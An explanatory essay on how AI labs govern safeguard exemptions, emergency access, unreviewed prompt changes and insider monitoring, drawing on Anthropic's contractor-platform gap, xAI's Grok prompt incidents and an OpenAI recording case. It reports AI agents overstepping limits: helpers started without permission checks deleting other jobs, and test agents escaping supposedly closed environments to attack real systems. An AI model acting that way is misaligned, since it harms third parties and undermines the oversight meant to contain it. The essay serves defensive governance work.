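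Substitute controls are the hardest part to get right. In 2025, Anthropic's policy required it to show that the controls on trusted users with reduced safeguards would "provide equivalent levels of assurance". The policy suggested a combination of vetting, secure access, monitoring, stored logs and incident response plans. This standard is demanding because a classifier acts before the user sees an answer, while the chemist acts afterwards.

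How much the delay matters depends on the harm. Anthropic assumed that an amateur trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If so, a chemist who notices the misuse on the second day prevents most of the damage. If a single answer is enough, she notices too late, so the researcher should not work alone.

The lab can test whether the chemist is an adequate substitute for the classifier, even against slower harms, by sending 20 known harmful questions through the exempt account without telling her. If the classifier would have blocked 19 and she reports 12, the two controls are not equivalent.

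### Making exemptions end

Suppose a lab grants 40 exemptions a month and never ends any. After a year, 480 are standing. If each one lasts a month, only about 40 are standing at any time, although the lab has granted just as many. Renewals can undo much of this benefit:

| How long exemptions last | Standing after a year |
|---|---|
| No expiry | 480 |
| One month, with nine in ten renewed each month | 287 |
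| Three months, with no renewals | 120 |
| One month, with half renewed each month | 80 |
| One month, with no renewals | 40 |

The number of exemptions matters even if every exempt person is honest. If thieves steal one in every thousand exempt accounts each month, a lab with 480 exemptions should expect nearly six thefts a year, while a lab with 40 should expect about one every two years. Fewer exemptions also take much less time to review. At ten minutes each, 480 take two full working weeks and 40 take less than a day.

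The software that applies an exemption should automatically restore the safeguard on the end date, because a date recorded only in a spreadsheet relies on someone remembering to act on it. The software should also restore the safeguard if the person changes jobs, if nobody has used the exemption for two weeks, or if a new model replaces the one named in the record.

A renewal should be a new request with evidence that the exemption is being used. The researcher might write that he has collected 210 of his 300 answers and needs two more weeks. If reviewers see only an "extend" button, they will tend to press it, and the lab will soon be in the situation described in the second row of the table.

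Automatic expiry can do harm too. A hospital's exemption might lapse while a doctor is trying to treat a poisoned child. A six-month term suits hospitals better than a one-month term, and the lab should send warnings 30 days and seven days before it ends. If the hospital hasn't replied but still uses the exemption every day, someone at the lab should call. But the lab shouldn't make the exemption permanent just to avoid renewals, since the hospital's staff and security may be different in two years.

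### Emergency access

At 3 a.m. on a Sunday, an incident responder sees an account that seems to be getting past the chemistry filter by a method nobody recognises. She can suspend the account immediately. But to learn what the user obtained, she needs approval to read conversations that staff can't normally open and replay them on a copy of the product with the classifier off, and everyone who could give that approval is asleep.

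NIST's security catalogue allows for situations like hers. It recognises that an organisation may bypass its normal approval process when it activates an emergency account, and it includes a control that automatically removes or disables such accounts after a set period. A lab could build on that as follows:

1. The responder opens an incident record and writes one sentence about what she needs and why.
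2. She signs in with her physical security key, and the software gives her a set of permissions that reviewers approved in advance.
3. The software alerts the duty manager and the classifier's owner, and records everything she does.
4. Her access ends after four hours. Any extension needs a second person's approval.
5. By the end of the next working day, someone who took no part in the response compares what she did with what the incident required.

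The permissions allow reading the relevant records and running tests on a closed copy, but not loosening the live product or stopping the recording. The vice-president of sales would gain nothing by calling her demonstration an emergency, because these permissions wouldn't switch off the bank's filter.

The later review must be able to find fault. If the responder opened forty customers' conversations when the alert concerned one, the reviewer should ask why. She may have been looking for other accounts that used the same method, which would be a good reason to add that task to the approved permissions. But if the lab punishes honest misjudgments, the next responder will wait for a manager to wake up while the attack continues.

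The lab should also count how often people use this route. If they use it thirty times in a month, the ordinary process is probably too slow. If nobody uses it for a year, the lab should run a drill, because the access may not work.

### Anthropic's rules for exempt customers

Anthropic has published more than most labs about customers who work without its classifiers. It said in its 2025 safeguards report that it exempted users only where their legitimate business needs required it. Staff vetted each user by hand, checking whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies and how well it protected its information.

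After approving an exemption, Anthropic monitored what the customer did and required it to meet security standards. It also paid outside firms to watch for leaked API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the model. The firms looked particularly for criminal markets selling keys from exempt organisations. Anthropic had judged it unlikely overall that an attacker would pose as a trusted customer or steal a real one's key.

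These rules cover most of what belongs in an exemption record, but not an expiry date or the name of the person who approves the exemption. Individual contracts may include both. Still, the permissions that Anthropic gives its own staff to use model weights expire automatically, and its customers' exemptions should too.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic lists access controls for exempt users among the protections it will maintain or improve. Its recommendations for when AI can automate AI research also include an internal usage policy and attention to internal tools that are less restricted than a lab's products. This advice is sensible, but labs have needed it for some time. Anthropic had a vetting process for customers but didn't know that a far larger group of contractors was working without biological classifiers.

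### Eleven months without biological classifiers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, disclosed a gap in safeguards on the company's human feedback platforms, where paid workers talk to a model and judge its answers to help improve it. Anthropic had first released models protected by blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), those classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms from then until April 2026.

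Roughly 50,000 workers had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges, or some 2,700 per worker and around 400,000 a day in total. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the model rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

The cause was a flag, a label on the traffic that determines how the software handles it. Anthropic had meant this flag for internal use only, but the contractors' traffic carried it too. The flag turned off blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have marked as suspicious, so no suspicious conversation reached a reviewer. The contractors had no blocked requests to complain about, and the lack of alerts looked the same as a lack of misuse.

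The contractors therefore had an exemption at least as broad as the trusted customers had, with few of the conditions:

| Anthropic's rules for exempt customers | The contractor platforms |
|---|---|
| The customer has a legitimate business need | One flag exempted all the traffic, whatever the task |
| Anthropic vets the customer by hand | Outside vendors vetted the workers |
| Anthropic monitors use | The flag also turned off the record of suspicious conversations |

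Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. It added in a footnote that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

Anthropic discovered the gap after publishing its previous risk report in February, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026). It is unclear what led staff to it. In April, an outside tip exposed another problem on the same platforms, where a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. One of these models was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable, which they could access for about two weeks without biological classifiers to block requests. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and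 closed the route the same day.

The longer gap also ended in April, though Anthropic's public explanation covers the cause in much more detail than the repair. Turning the classifiers back on would fix the immediate problem. To prevent a repeat, the company would also need to keep logging on when blocking is off, and stop outside traffic from carrying an internal flag.

### Looking for misuse afterwards

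Because the alerts were missing, Anthropic had to review the conversations themselves. It used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check everything people had typed on the platforms during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the review used retained transcripts. Without them, the company would have had almost nothing to examine.

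Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming. Staff read all 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have served either a good or a bad purpose.

This is more reassuring about ordinary contractors than about red-teamers, because a dangerous question in a red-teaming transcript looks like part of the job, and Anthropic had itself named red-teaming as a way for an attacker to get in. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 flagged ones, and only one of the 378 was real misuse, staff had about an 8% chance of reading it. If there were ten such transcripts, the chance of missing all of them was still more than 40%. A small team could have read the other 348 in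 a few days. Even then, a reader might not be able to tell a malicious red-teamer from a diligent one without checking each conversation against the worker's assignment.

Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and it believes an amateur would need sustained help. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, disputes this general assumption, arguing that someone may be stuck on only one or a few problems, so a single conversation could make a substantial difference. Neither side has direct evidence, since nobody can run the experiment. If Zvi is right, the length of the conversations is a poor guide to their danger, and Anthropic's argument depends mainly on what staff found when they read the transcripts.

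Anthropic was less confident about its safeguards in general, writing that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also admitted that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low.

Anthropic had planned checks that could have caught the problem much sooner. In May 2025, the month the gap opened, it said it would keep an inventory of the places where people could use its models, assess whether it could still provide classifiers in each, and continuously test for consistency between products. Those checks could work only on places that someone had added to the inventory.

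The same document shows that Anthropic would have considered the failure serious if it had foreseen it. Anthropic expected effective, publicly known jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. In a footnote, it said that a period when its output classifiers were down and harmful questions got answers would be somewhat worse than a period with such a jailbreak, and that it expected such outages to be rare. On the contractor platforms, the failure lasted eleven months. The comparison is limited because the public couldn't use those platforms, but exempting 50,000 people whom Anthropic hadn't vetted is a large exception to a rule about trusted users.

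### Exemptions that spread to AI agents

An exemption can also pass from a person to an AI agent, a model that carries out a task by using software tools. Anthropic described an incident, which ai.rud.is covers in detail, involving an agent on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. An employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor automatically monitored had given the agent an open-ended task that involved starting further agents.

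Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the main agent started these helpers with their permission checks turned off. The helpers were also unmonitored. People found out when one of them deleted a large number of other jobs running on the computers. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record of what happened.

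The employee's work went unlogged, and the old instructions removed the permission checks. Either gap alone might have looked tolerable, because someone working without logging would still have had to get past the checks, and an agent that skipped the checks would still have left a record for investigators.

An exemption should therefore apply only to the person and task named in its record, and not pass automatically to anything that person starts. If the employee's agent needs ten helpers, they should start with the normal safeguards, and he can request an exemption for any that can't do the work with those in place. To save him from filing ten requests, one could cover all ten helpers if it states their number and what they may do.

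Anthropic says it now has blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published later in August, said the company had expanded monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These controls address the honest mistake in this case, but they may not stop an employee who wants to avoid monitoring.

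### Removing safeguards for a test

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for tests with reduced safeguards to find out how much help a determined attacker could get from a model. A model that refuses the task would seem safer than it is, so the tests use a version that rarely refuses on safety grounds, with the most powerful settings and the best available tools.

Although this is a sensible way to measure capabilities, it is incomplete as an exemption. OpenAI's leadership approved the general method when it adopted the framework, but the framework doesn't require a named person to approve each test, the network it runs on or the date it ends. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations mainly concern whether a model's safeguards are good enough for deployment, and research tests happen before that decision.

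In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It is unclear who approved the test or whether anyone outside the team examined the arrangements. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and described the agents as supposedly isolated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). OpenAI's main substitute control was therefore the closed environment it usually uses during research, which was meant to contain whatever the model tried.

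The assumption that a closed environment will contain the model is particularly weak in a hacking test, because the test measures how well the model can break into computer systems and the environment is one. The better the model does, the less the lab can rely on the environment to contain it, so a test that raised no concern with last year's model may be dangerous with this year's. An approver should ask what would happen if the model got out and how quickly someone would notice. For the strongest models, the safest arrangement is a set of machines with no physical connection to the internet and a person watching who can cut the power.

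The exemption record should list internet access separately. ai.rud.is describes tests in which AISI removed the normal safeguards and deliberately gave models access to the internet. AISI ran one challenge 122 times in late July, using several models. In ten of those runs, models took action against real targets. They took 19 actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without its cybersecurity classifiers. There may have been good scientific reasons both for removing the safeguards and for allowing internet access, but together these choices left very little to stop a model from reaching a stranger's computer.

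When an outside organisation runs the test, the lab also depends on controls it can't see. Anthropic found four cases in which its models had reached the open internet and attacked real systems during evaluations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the same outside partner built all four evaluations. Anthropic now asks every organisation to commit to a set of practices before testing Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards.

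A written commitment helps, but the partner that built those evaluations might have signed one in good faith and still been wrong, because an environment can be open to the internet without its designers knowing. Before handing over the exempt model, the lab could ask for a short trial in which an ordinary model, with all its safeguards on, tries to load a harmless web page that the lab controls. If the page records a visit, the environment is open to the internet, and the real test can wait until someone has fixed it.

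## Finding changes that were never reviewed

Review, two-person approval and expiry dates only work on changes that someone submits. An employee may skip the process because he thinks his edit is too small to matter, and a software update can alter a setting unintentionally. A lab therefore also has to search for changes that nobody reviewed. The best-known examples come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok answers posts on his social network X. xAI had three public incidents involving Grok's instructions in less than five months.

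### Three changes to Grok

In February 2025, users reading Grok's system prompt noticed a new line telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added the line, thinking it would help, without asking anyone at the company to confirm it (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*). He also said that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved.

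Babuschkin also said that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture. But the real fault was that one person could change the instructions for every user, which an employee who had absorbed the culture could also have done. Babuschkin thought the episode showed the system working as it should, but outsiders caught the edit only because xAI let users see the prompt and some of them happened to look.

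The second change was much more conspicuous. On May 14, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball, video games or a streaming service. Late the next day, xAI said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said it already had a review process for prompt changes, which whoever made this one had circumvented.

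xAI did not name the person or explain how the edit got past the review. VentureBeat thought it could have been a political stunt, a protest by a disgruntled employee or a failed experiment. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told Newsday (2025) that the answers kept making nearly identical points, which suggested that someone had hard-coded them. She also thought a mistake had made them appear far more often than intended. If she is right, the edit came to light within hours largely because its author did it badly.

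Nothing public shows that Musk ordered the edit. People asked whether he was responsible because the answers echoed views he had shared, but that resemblance is not evidence that he ordered it. When users asked Grok, it answered that a "rogue employee" was responsible. That isn't evidence either, because the chatbot had no access to xAI's personnel records and may have drawn on the company's statement.

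On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation, given a few days later, that an update to code upstream of the chatbot had restored a set of old instructions at about 11 p.m. on July 7. The instructions stayed live for 16 hours, until the company disabled the chatbot on X.

To find the cause, staff removed parts of the instructions and watched what changed. The findings, quoted in Willison (2025), point to three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The third told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which produced more hate when the post was hateful.

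Musk gave different explanations. On July 9 he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to PolitiFact. Three days later he posted that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the foundation model, the trained model underneath (Maginative, 2025). xAI had said that the faulty update was independent of that model.

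All three accounts could be partly true, since bad instructions can bring out tendencies a model learned in training, and users can then exploit them. But each calls for a different fix, and outsiders can't test which matters most. It is also unclear whether anyone at xAI reviewed the July update. A reviewer could have read the new code and approved it without realising that it would restore the old text.

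### What became of xAI's promises

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so the public could review every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review, and a 24-hour team to handle bad answers that automated systems missed.

xAI only partly kept its first promise. It put prompts on GitHub that same week, but in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison pointed out that the line about political correctness, which xAI blamed for the July episode, had never appeared in the published history. xAI was updating the published copy by hand, and he suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

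On the day of Grok's worst posts in July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported users' complaints about a new instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. The change was real, but xAI later blamed different text, which was not in the visible instructions.

xAI did publish the replacement prompt, and in mid-July it shared further edits for Grok 4, its newest model at the time. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a directory entry, still described the collection in 2026, although it is unclear how closely the published files matched what Grok was running. Willison wrote in 2026 that Anthropic was the only major lab publishing the system prompts of its chat products, so he evidently didn't count xAI's.

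Outsiders can't verify the second promise. The July instructions arrived through a code update rather than an edit to the prompt, so a new check on prompt edits might have worked perfectly and still missed them.

The July episode was a fair test of the monitoring team, and the result was poor. The update went out late in the evening, xAI said it observed the bad answers the next morning, and the chatbot kept posting until mid-afternoon. In May, before the team existed, staff had fixed the problem on the day it began. Perhaps the monitors were slow to notice, or they noticed but had no authority to switch anything off. Overnight monitoring doesn't shorten an incident much if the monitors have to wait for managers to wake up and act.

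Grok's later troubles mostly had causes other than unapproved changes. In August 2026, users manipulated the chatbot into making false accusations against Musk and calling for his assassination, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator*. This did not require an employee to change a setting. On December 1, MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reported a lawsuit against Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February. The state alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children and that warnings from staff went unheeded. If these untested allegations are true, people inside the company knew about the problem, and a search for unapproved changes would not have helped.

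### How software can find an unapproved change

The February and May edits were instructions for Grok to omit or insert certain content, and neither loosened a filter. A lab that checked only for loosened safeguards would have missed both, so the search has to cover every change to a safety-relevant setting, whether or not it loosens a safeguard.

The starting point is version control, software that keeps every past version of a file along with the author and date of each edit. The lab should store its prompts, thresholds, exemption lists and logging switches this way. When two reviewers approve an edit, the software computes a fingerprint of the new version, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered even a comma. The lab can then enforce the approval in four steps:

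1. The release system installs only versions whose fingerprints are on the approved list.
2. Every five minutes, a separate program takes the fingerprint of what each server is actually running.
3. If a fingerprint isn't on the list, the program alerts the engineer on call and someone outside the team that owns the setting.
4. The engineer restores the last approved version, unless the log shows that a colleague has just tightened the rule in an emergency.

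Steps 2 to 4 are needed because step 1 can fail. xAI had a review process in May and someone got around it, and any lab will have a few engineers who can reach the servers directly when something breaks. The team that edits the settings shouldn't run the comparison program, and changes to that program should need two approvals too.

The comparison must cover everything the model receives. The software typically assembles a prompt from several pieces, including the standing instructions, the date and the user's post, so the full text differs each time. The comparison program therefore has to check each fixed piece separately and raise an alert if one has no approval. In July, this check would have flagged the block of old instructions, even if the main prompt file had not changed since its review.

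Old approvals should also expire. If reviewers approved those instructions for an earlier version of Grok and nobody withdrew the approval, the program would have found a match and raised no alert.

Applied to Grok, the main defences would probably have performed as follows:

| Defence | February | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install only approved versions | Stops the edit, because nobody else had approved it | Stops it, unless the person could also get around the release system | Stops it only if approval of the old text had lapsed |
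| Compare what is running with what reviewers approved | Finds it within minutes | Finds it within minutes | Finds it if the check covers text that code adds |
| Test the chatbot's behaviour | Finds it if a test asks about Musk or Trump | Finds it with almost any question | Finds it if a test includes a hateful post |

Behaviour tests are the only defence in the table that works when the approved text itself is at fault. After every change, and every hour in between, a program sends the live product a fixed set of questions through an ordinary account and compares the answers with earlier ones. These tests are good at catching failures that affect many answers. A set of 100 questions has a 99% chance of producing at least one bad answer if a change spoils one answer in 20, but only about a 10% chance if it spoils one in 1,000. The lab can improve those odds by adding questions on subjects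 where someone might want to steer the answers, such as elections, the company's owner and its competitors.

Finding the change is only useful if the lab can undo it quickly. A rollback should restore the prompt, the code that assembles it and the classifier settings together, because restoring only the prompt in July would have left the faulty code in place. If the lab had run a comparison every five minutes and a rollback had taken ten, the bad instructions would have been live for at most about 15 minutes instead of 16 hours. The person on duty must be allowed to start the rollback alone, as with any other change that tightens the rules.

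### Protecting the records from the people in them

Investigators use the audit log to find out who made a change. NIST's rule that access administrators should not also run the audit function is meant to protect the log from tampering. But a small team may have only two or three people who understand the system, and who end up doing both jobs.

Three measures help keep the logs reliable. The lab can immediately copy each entry to a separate system, where the original system's administrators can read it but not edit or delete it. It can also include in each entry a fingerprint of the one before, so that if someone later rewrites an entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next. Even rewriting the whole chain would be detectable if someone outside the team holds a recent fingerprint. Finally, because missing records can look just like an absence of misuse, as Anthropic's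 contractor platforms showed, the lab should send a harmless test event through every log each hour and raise an alarm if it doesn't arrive.

Even a perfect log may not record that an executive ordered a change. If an executive tells an engineer to make an edit, the log will show the engineer's name and her approvers' names, but the executive's name will appear only if the lab requires him to sign an override. An engineer who expects to take the blame has a good reason to insist on that signature.

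### What published prompts reveal

Publishing a prompt lets people outside the company look for bad changes, which worked in February. It also lets them argue about rules the company chose deliberately. For example, The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported that the prompts revised after the July episode still encouraged politically incorrect claims if Grok could support them with solid evidence. Automatic publication might also deter an employee who knows that strangers will see his edit within the hour.

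But a prompt is only one layer of control. The Decoder noted that xAI disclosed little about Grok's training data or how it aligned the model. Published prompts also don't include classifier thresholds, exemptions or logging switches, so someone could make most of the changes in the lab's inventory without changing the published prompt.

Even a complete and accurate prompt may not explain what the model does. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering some contentious questions. According to xAI, as relayed by Willison, the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own but, knowing that xAI had made it, looked for what the company or Musk had said. xAI added an instruction against this to the published prompt, with a note that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works" (quoted in The Decoder, 2025). The cause was in the model's training, so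 reading the prompt could not have revealed it.

The largest limitation is that outsiders have to trust that the company is using the text it published. In July xAI wasn't, and outsiders learned this only because it quoted the offending lines in its apology. Unlike a volunteer reading GitHub, an independent auditor with access to the running system could compare the two texts.

### Why most alarms are false

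Software can show that nobody approved a change, but not why someone made it. The February employee had permission to edit the prompt, and by xAI's account he thought he was helping. An employee who wanted to please his boss, or to embarrass him, could have made the same edit. Searching for unapproved changes will also miss some people who mean harm, because they will get their requests approved by giving false reasons.

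Some labs may therefore want a detector that looks for suspicious changes, whether or not anyone approved them. It might be based on who made each change, what the change affected and how it compares with that person's usual work. But when improper changes are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a lab makes 20,000 changes a year and 10 of them are improper. A detector that catches 90% of the improper changes and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 9 improper changes and about 200 proper ones.

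If 10 of 20,000 changes are improper, a detector that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 19,990 will raise about 209 alarms. About 200 of those will be false, so only about 4% of the alarms will be real, and one improper change will still get through.

The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson explained this problem for intrusion detection, the search for hackers in a network, in a paper published in 2000. When attacks are rare, he argued, the rate of false alarms limits how useful a detector can be. The same is true here:

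| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9 | 20 | 31% |

Catching nearly every improper change hardly improves the last column, while cutting false alarms to a tenth makes it about seven times better. A lab choosing between two detectors should therefore ask about false alarms first, although vendors tend to advertise the share of threats their detectors catch.

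A detector can be worth having even if only about 4% of its alarms are correct. A change picked at random has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being improper, while a flagged change has a chance of about 1 in 23. If each alarm takes an hour to investigate, 209 alarms a year would take one person about five weeks, which is manageable for a large lab. But the lab shouldn't treat an alarm as an accusation, because about 22 out of 23 flagged changes are not improper. The first message to the engineer should ask what the change was for.

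False alarms become a bigger problem when the lab monitors people instead of changes. A detector that scores each of 3,000 employees every month and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones would raise roughly 360 false alarms a year, perhaps to find a single dishonest person. If the monthly errors are independent, an honest employee has about an 11% chance of being flagged at least once in a year. Staff who know this may also become reluctant to raise safety concerns.

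Comparing the running settings with the approved ones avoids most of this problem, because the lab can check directly whether they match. The comparison will still raise some alerts for innocent reasons, such as a server loading a new version a few minutes late, but engineers can find and remove most of these causes one by one. It makes sense to build this comparison first and use the suspicion-based detector only on changes that passed it.

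Nobody knows how many improper changes a real lab should expect. Only a handful of cases are public, and companies have little reason to disclose the ones that users never noticed, so the figure of ten in 20,000 is invented. If the true number were one in 20,000, the first detector in the table would raise over 200 alarms a year, and fewer than one in 200 would be real.

### The recorder at OpenAI

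A recent criminal case shows what security teams look for when they monitor people. In October 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on a charge of intercepting conversations with a hidden recording device. He has pleaded not guilty, and the allegations by prosecutors and OpenAI about his conduct have not yet been tested at trial.

A specialist team searching for surveillance equipment found a recorder in an OpenAI executive conference room on September 30, according to Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026). The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes the evidence in the criminal complaint against Alfozan, the arrested employee. Security footage showed him near the room nearly a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it or attend meetings there.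 He had also repeatedly used a workplace software tool to ask about the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. After the discovery, OpenAI installed a camera in the room, which allegedly recorded him checking behind the television where the recorder had been.

OpenAI dismissed Alfozan and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. At first the authorities presented the case as a national security matter. In October, prosecutors said Alfozan had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI project, and Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in custody as a flight risk.

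By November the case looked narrower. Prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, taken trade secrets or worked for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. On November 24, Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying there was "no spy story" in the case at that point. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI, and trade-secret material on his computer. His lawyer predicted that most or all of the government's concerns would prove illusory. The trial is due to start on January 20, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

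If the allegations are true, this is close to a textbook case for personnel monitoring. A person repeatedly went where he had no reason to be, asked about things his job didn't require and brought in equipment that no engineer needs. Guards, cameras and access records could in principle detect each of these actions because each departed from authorised behaviour.

Even so, detection may have been slow. The device had been in the conference room for about two days, but Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports that prosecutors say the recordings of OpenAI meetings came from throughout September. If so, he had been recording for weeks before the search.

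Hardly any of these signs would appear if someone asked to loosen a deployment rule. The contractor who wanted to exempt some test accounts from monitoring was secretly being paid by an outside group, but he was allowed in the building and the accounts were part of his job. He filed a ticket during working hours with a plausible reason, and a camera would have shown him working at his desk. Examining his finances might have revealed the payment, but an employer can't do that to everyone who files a ticket.

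The recorder was also plainly forbidden, whatever its purpose. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* quotes prosecutors arguing that Alfozan's conduct was criminal whether he wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government or both. They didn't need to establish his motive to charge him. When staff ask to loosen a deployment rule, motive can be the only difference between a bad idea and an attack, and investigators without a search warrant will find motive much harder to establish.

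### How well insider detection works

Most of what researchers know about insiders comes from detected cases. In one of the earliest systematic studies, published in 2004, the US Secret Service and CERT, a cybersecurity research group at Carnegie Mellon University, examined 23 incidents in banking and finance between 1996 and 2002. In 87% of them, the insiders used simple, legitimate commands. In 61%, the people who detected the incident were not responsible for security, and many were customers. Logs helped identify the insider in about three-quarters of cases.

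Something similar happened at xAI, where users outside the company noticed the February and May changes. This suggests that a lab should make it easy for customers to report odd behaviour and quickly pass those reports to someone who can check recent changes. CISA's guidance also relies heavily on people, treating colleagues as an important source of early warnings alongside technical monitoring. But 23 known incidents can't show what share of insiders went undetected, and banking fraud usually leaves a loss that someone eventually notices, while a loosened filter may not.

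Automated detection has done fairly well in experiments. Ted Senator and colleagues reported in 2013 on a system that analysed the computer use of about 5,500 people in a real organisation. A separate team had planted fake insider activity in two months of data. The system ranked each day of each person's activity by how suspicious it looked, and the top 50 results contained up to 65 times as many planted cases as 50 chosen at random.

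The 65-fold improvement is impressive, but its practical value is limited because malicious activity is rare. If one day's activity in 10,000 were malicious, only about one in 150 flagged days would be malicious even with that improvement. The planted cases also reflected the kinds of misconduct that the testers had imagined.

Many other studies use artificial data. In 2013, Joshua Glasser and Brian Lindauer, who worked with CERT, described how they generated records of imaginary employees because organisations are reluctant to share real ones. Researchers have since tested many detectors on CERT's artificial records. The results allow a fair comparison between methods, but a detector that finds a thief in these records may do much worse in a lab where engineers routinely work at night and change projects every month.

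Labs will find it even harder to tell whether a whole insider programme prevents harm. A lab that catches nobody for three years may have deterred every would-be offender, missed them all or never employed one, and its statistics would look the same in each case. Few organisations could run a controlled comparison of monitored and unmonitored departments, and serious incidents are so rare that it would take many years to produce a result.

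A lab can measure a smaller part of the problem much sooner. Once a quarter, with the board's permission, a trusted engineer could make a harmless unapproved edit to a live setting, such as swapping two words in the system prompt after tests have shown that the swap makes no difference. The lab would time how long it took someone to notice the edit, find out who made it and restore the approved version. If noticing it takes 16 hours, the comparison program isn't working properly.

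## Protecting staff who object and letting outsiders check

Software can find a change that nobody approved, but it can't identify an approved change as a mistake, which a reviewer who argued against it might be able to do. Suppose the chief executive has overridden the reviewers, and the cybersecurity classifier will be off until ten o'clock for the bank's demonstration. One reviewer, a safeguards engineer, still thinks this is dangerous.

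### What a reviewer can do after losing the argument

She should write her own objection into the request before the change goes live. The override record already contains the reviewers' recommendation, but a joint recommendation tends to soften the view of whoever objected most. Her note should include a prediction, for example that a guest could leave with working attack code and nobody would notice until morning. If the lab keeps such notes, it can check after a year how often the objectors were right.

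An engineer who objects can also decline to make the change. The lab should allow this without penalty, since another authorised engineer can make it. If every engineer declines, the chief executive learns that staff object more strongly than the written recommendation conveyed.

To have the decision reconsidered, she needs to appeal to someone who doesn't report to the person who made it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for this is called a differing professional opinion. A small panel that took no part in the decision reviews the objection, and the objector can propose candidates for one seat. A senior manager then decides in writing, and the objector can appeal. A lab could use a panel of two and a limit of five working days. A level 3 change should wait for the answer, while a level 2 change could go ahead if someone is watching it and can reverse it. The panel's answer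 would come too late for tonight's demonstration but would affect the next one.

If she fears for her job, she may prefer to report anonymously. Anonymity gives her limited protection, because perhaps six people knew about the override and only one of them objected in writing. The lab therefore has to protect people whose names colleagues can guess. A director could check a year later whether her pay, performance reviews and projects have suffered compared with her colleagues'.

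She should also be free to go straight to the board's safety committee or a regulator, because the executive who would normally receive her complaint may be the person it concerns. The lab should tell staff in advance, in writing, what they may share with each recipient and how.

### The channels at OpenAI and Anthropic

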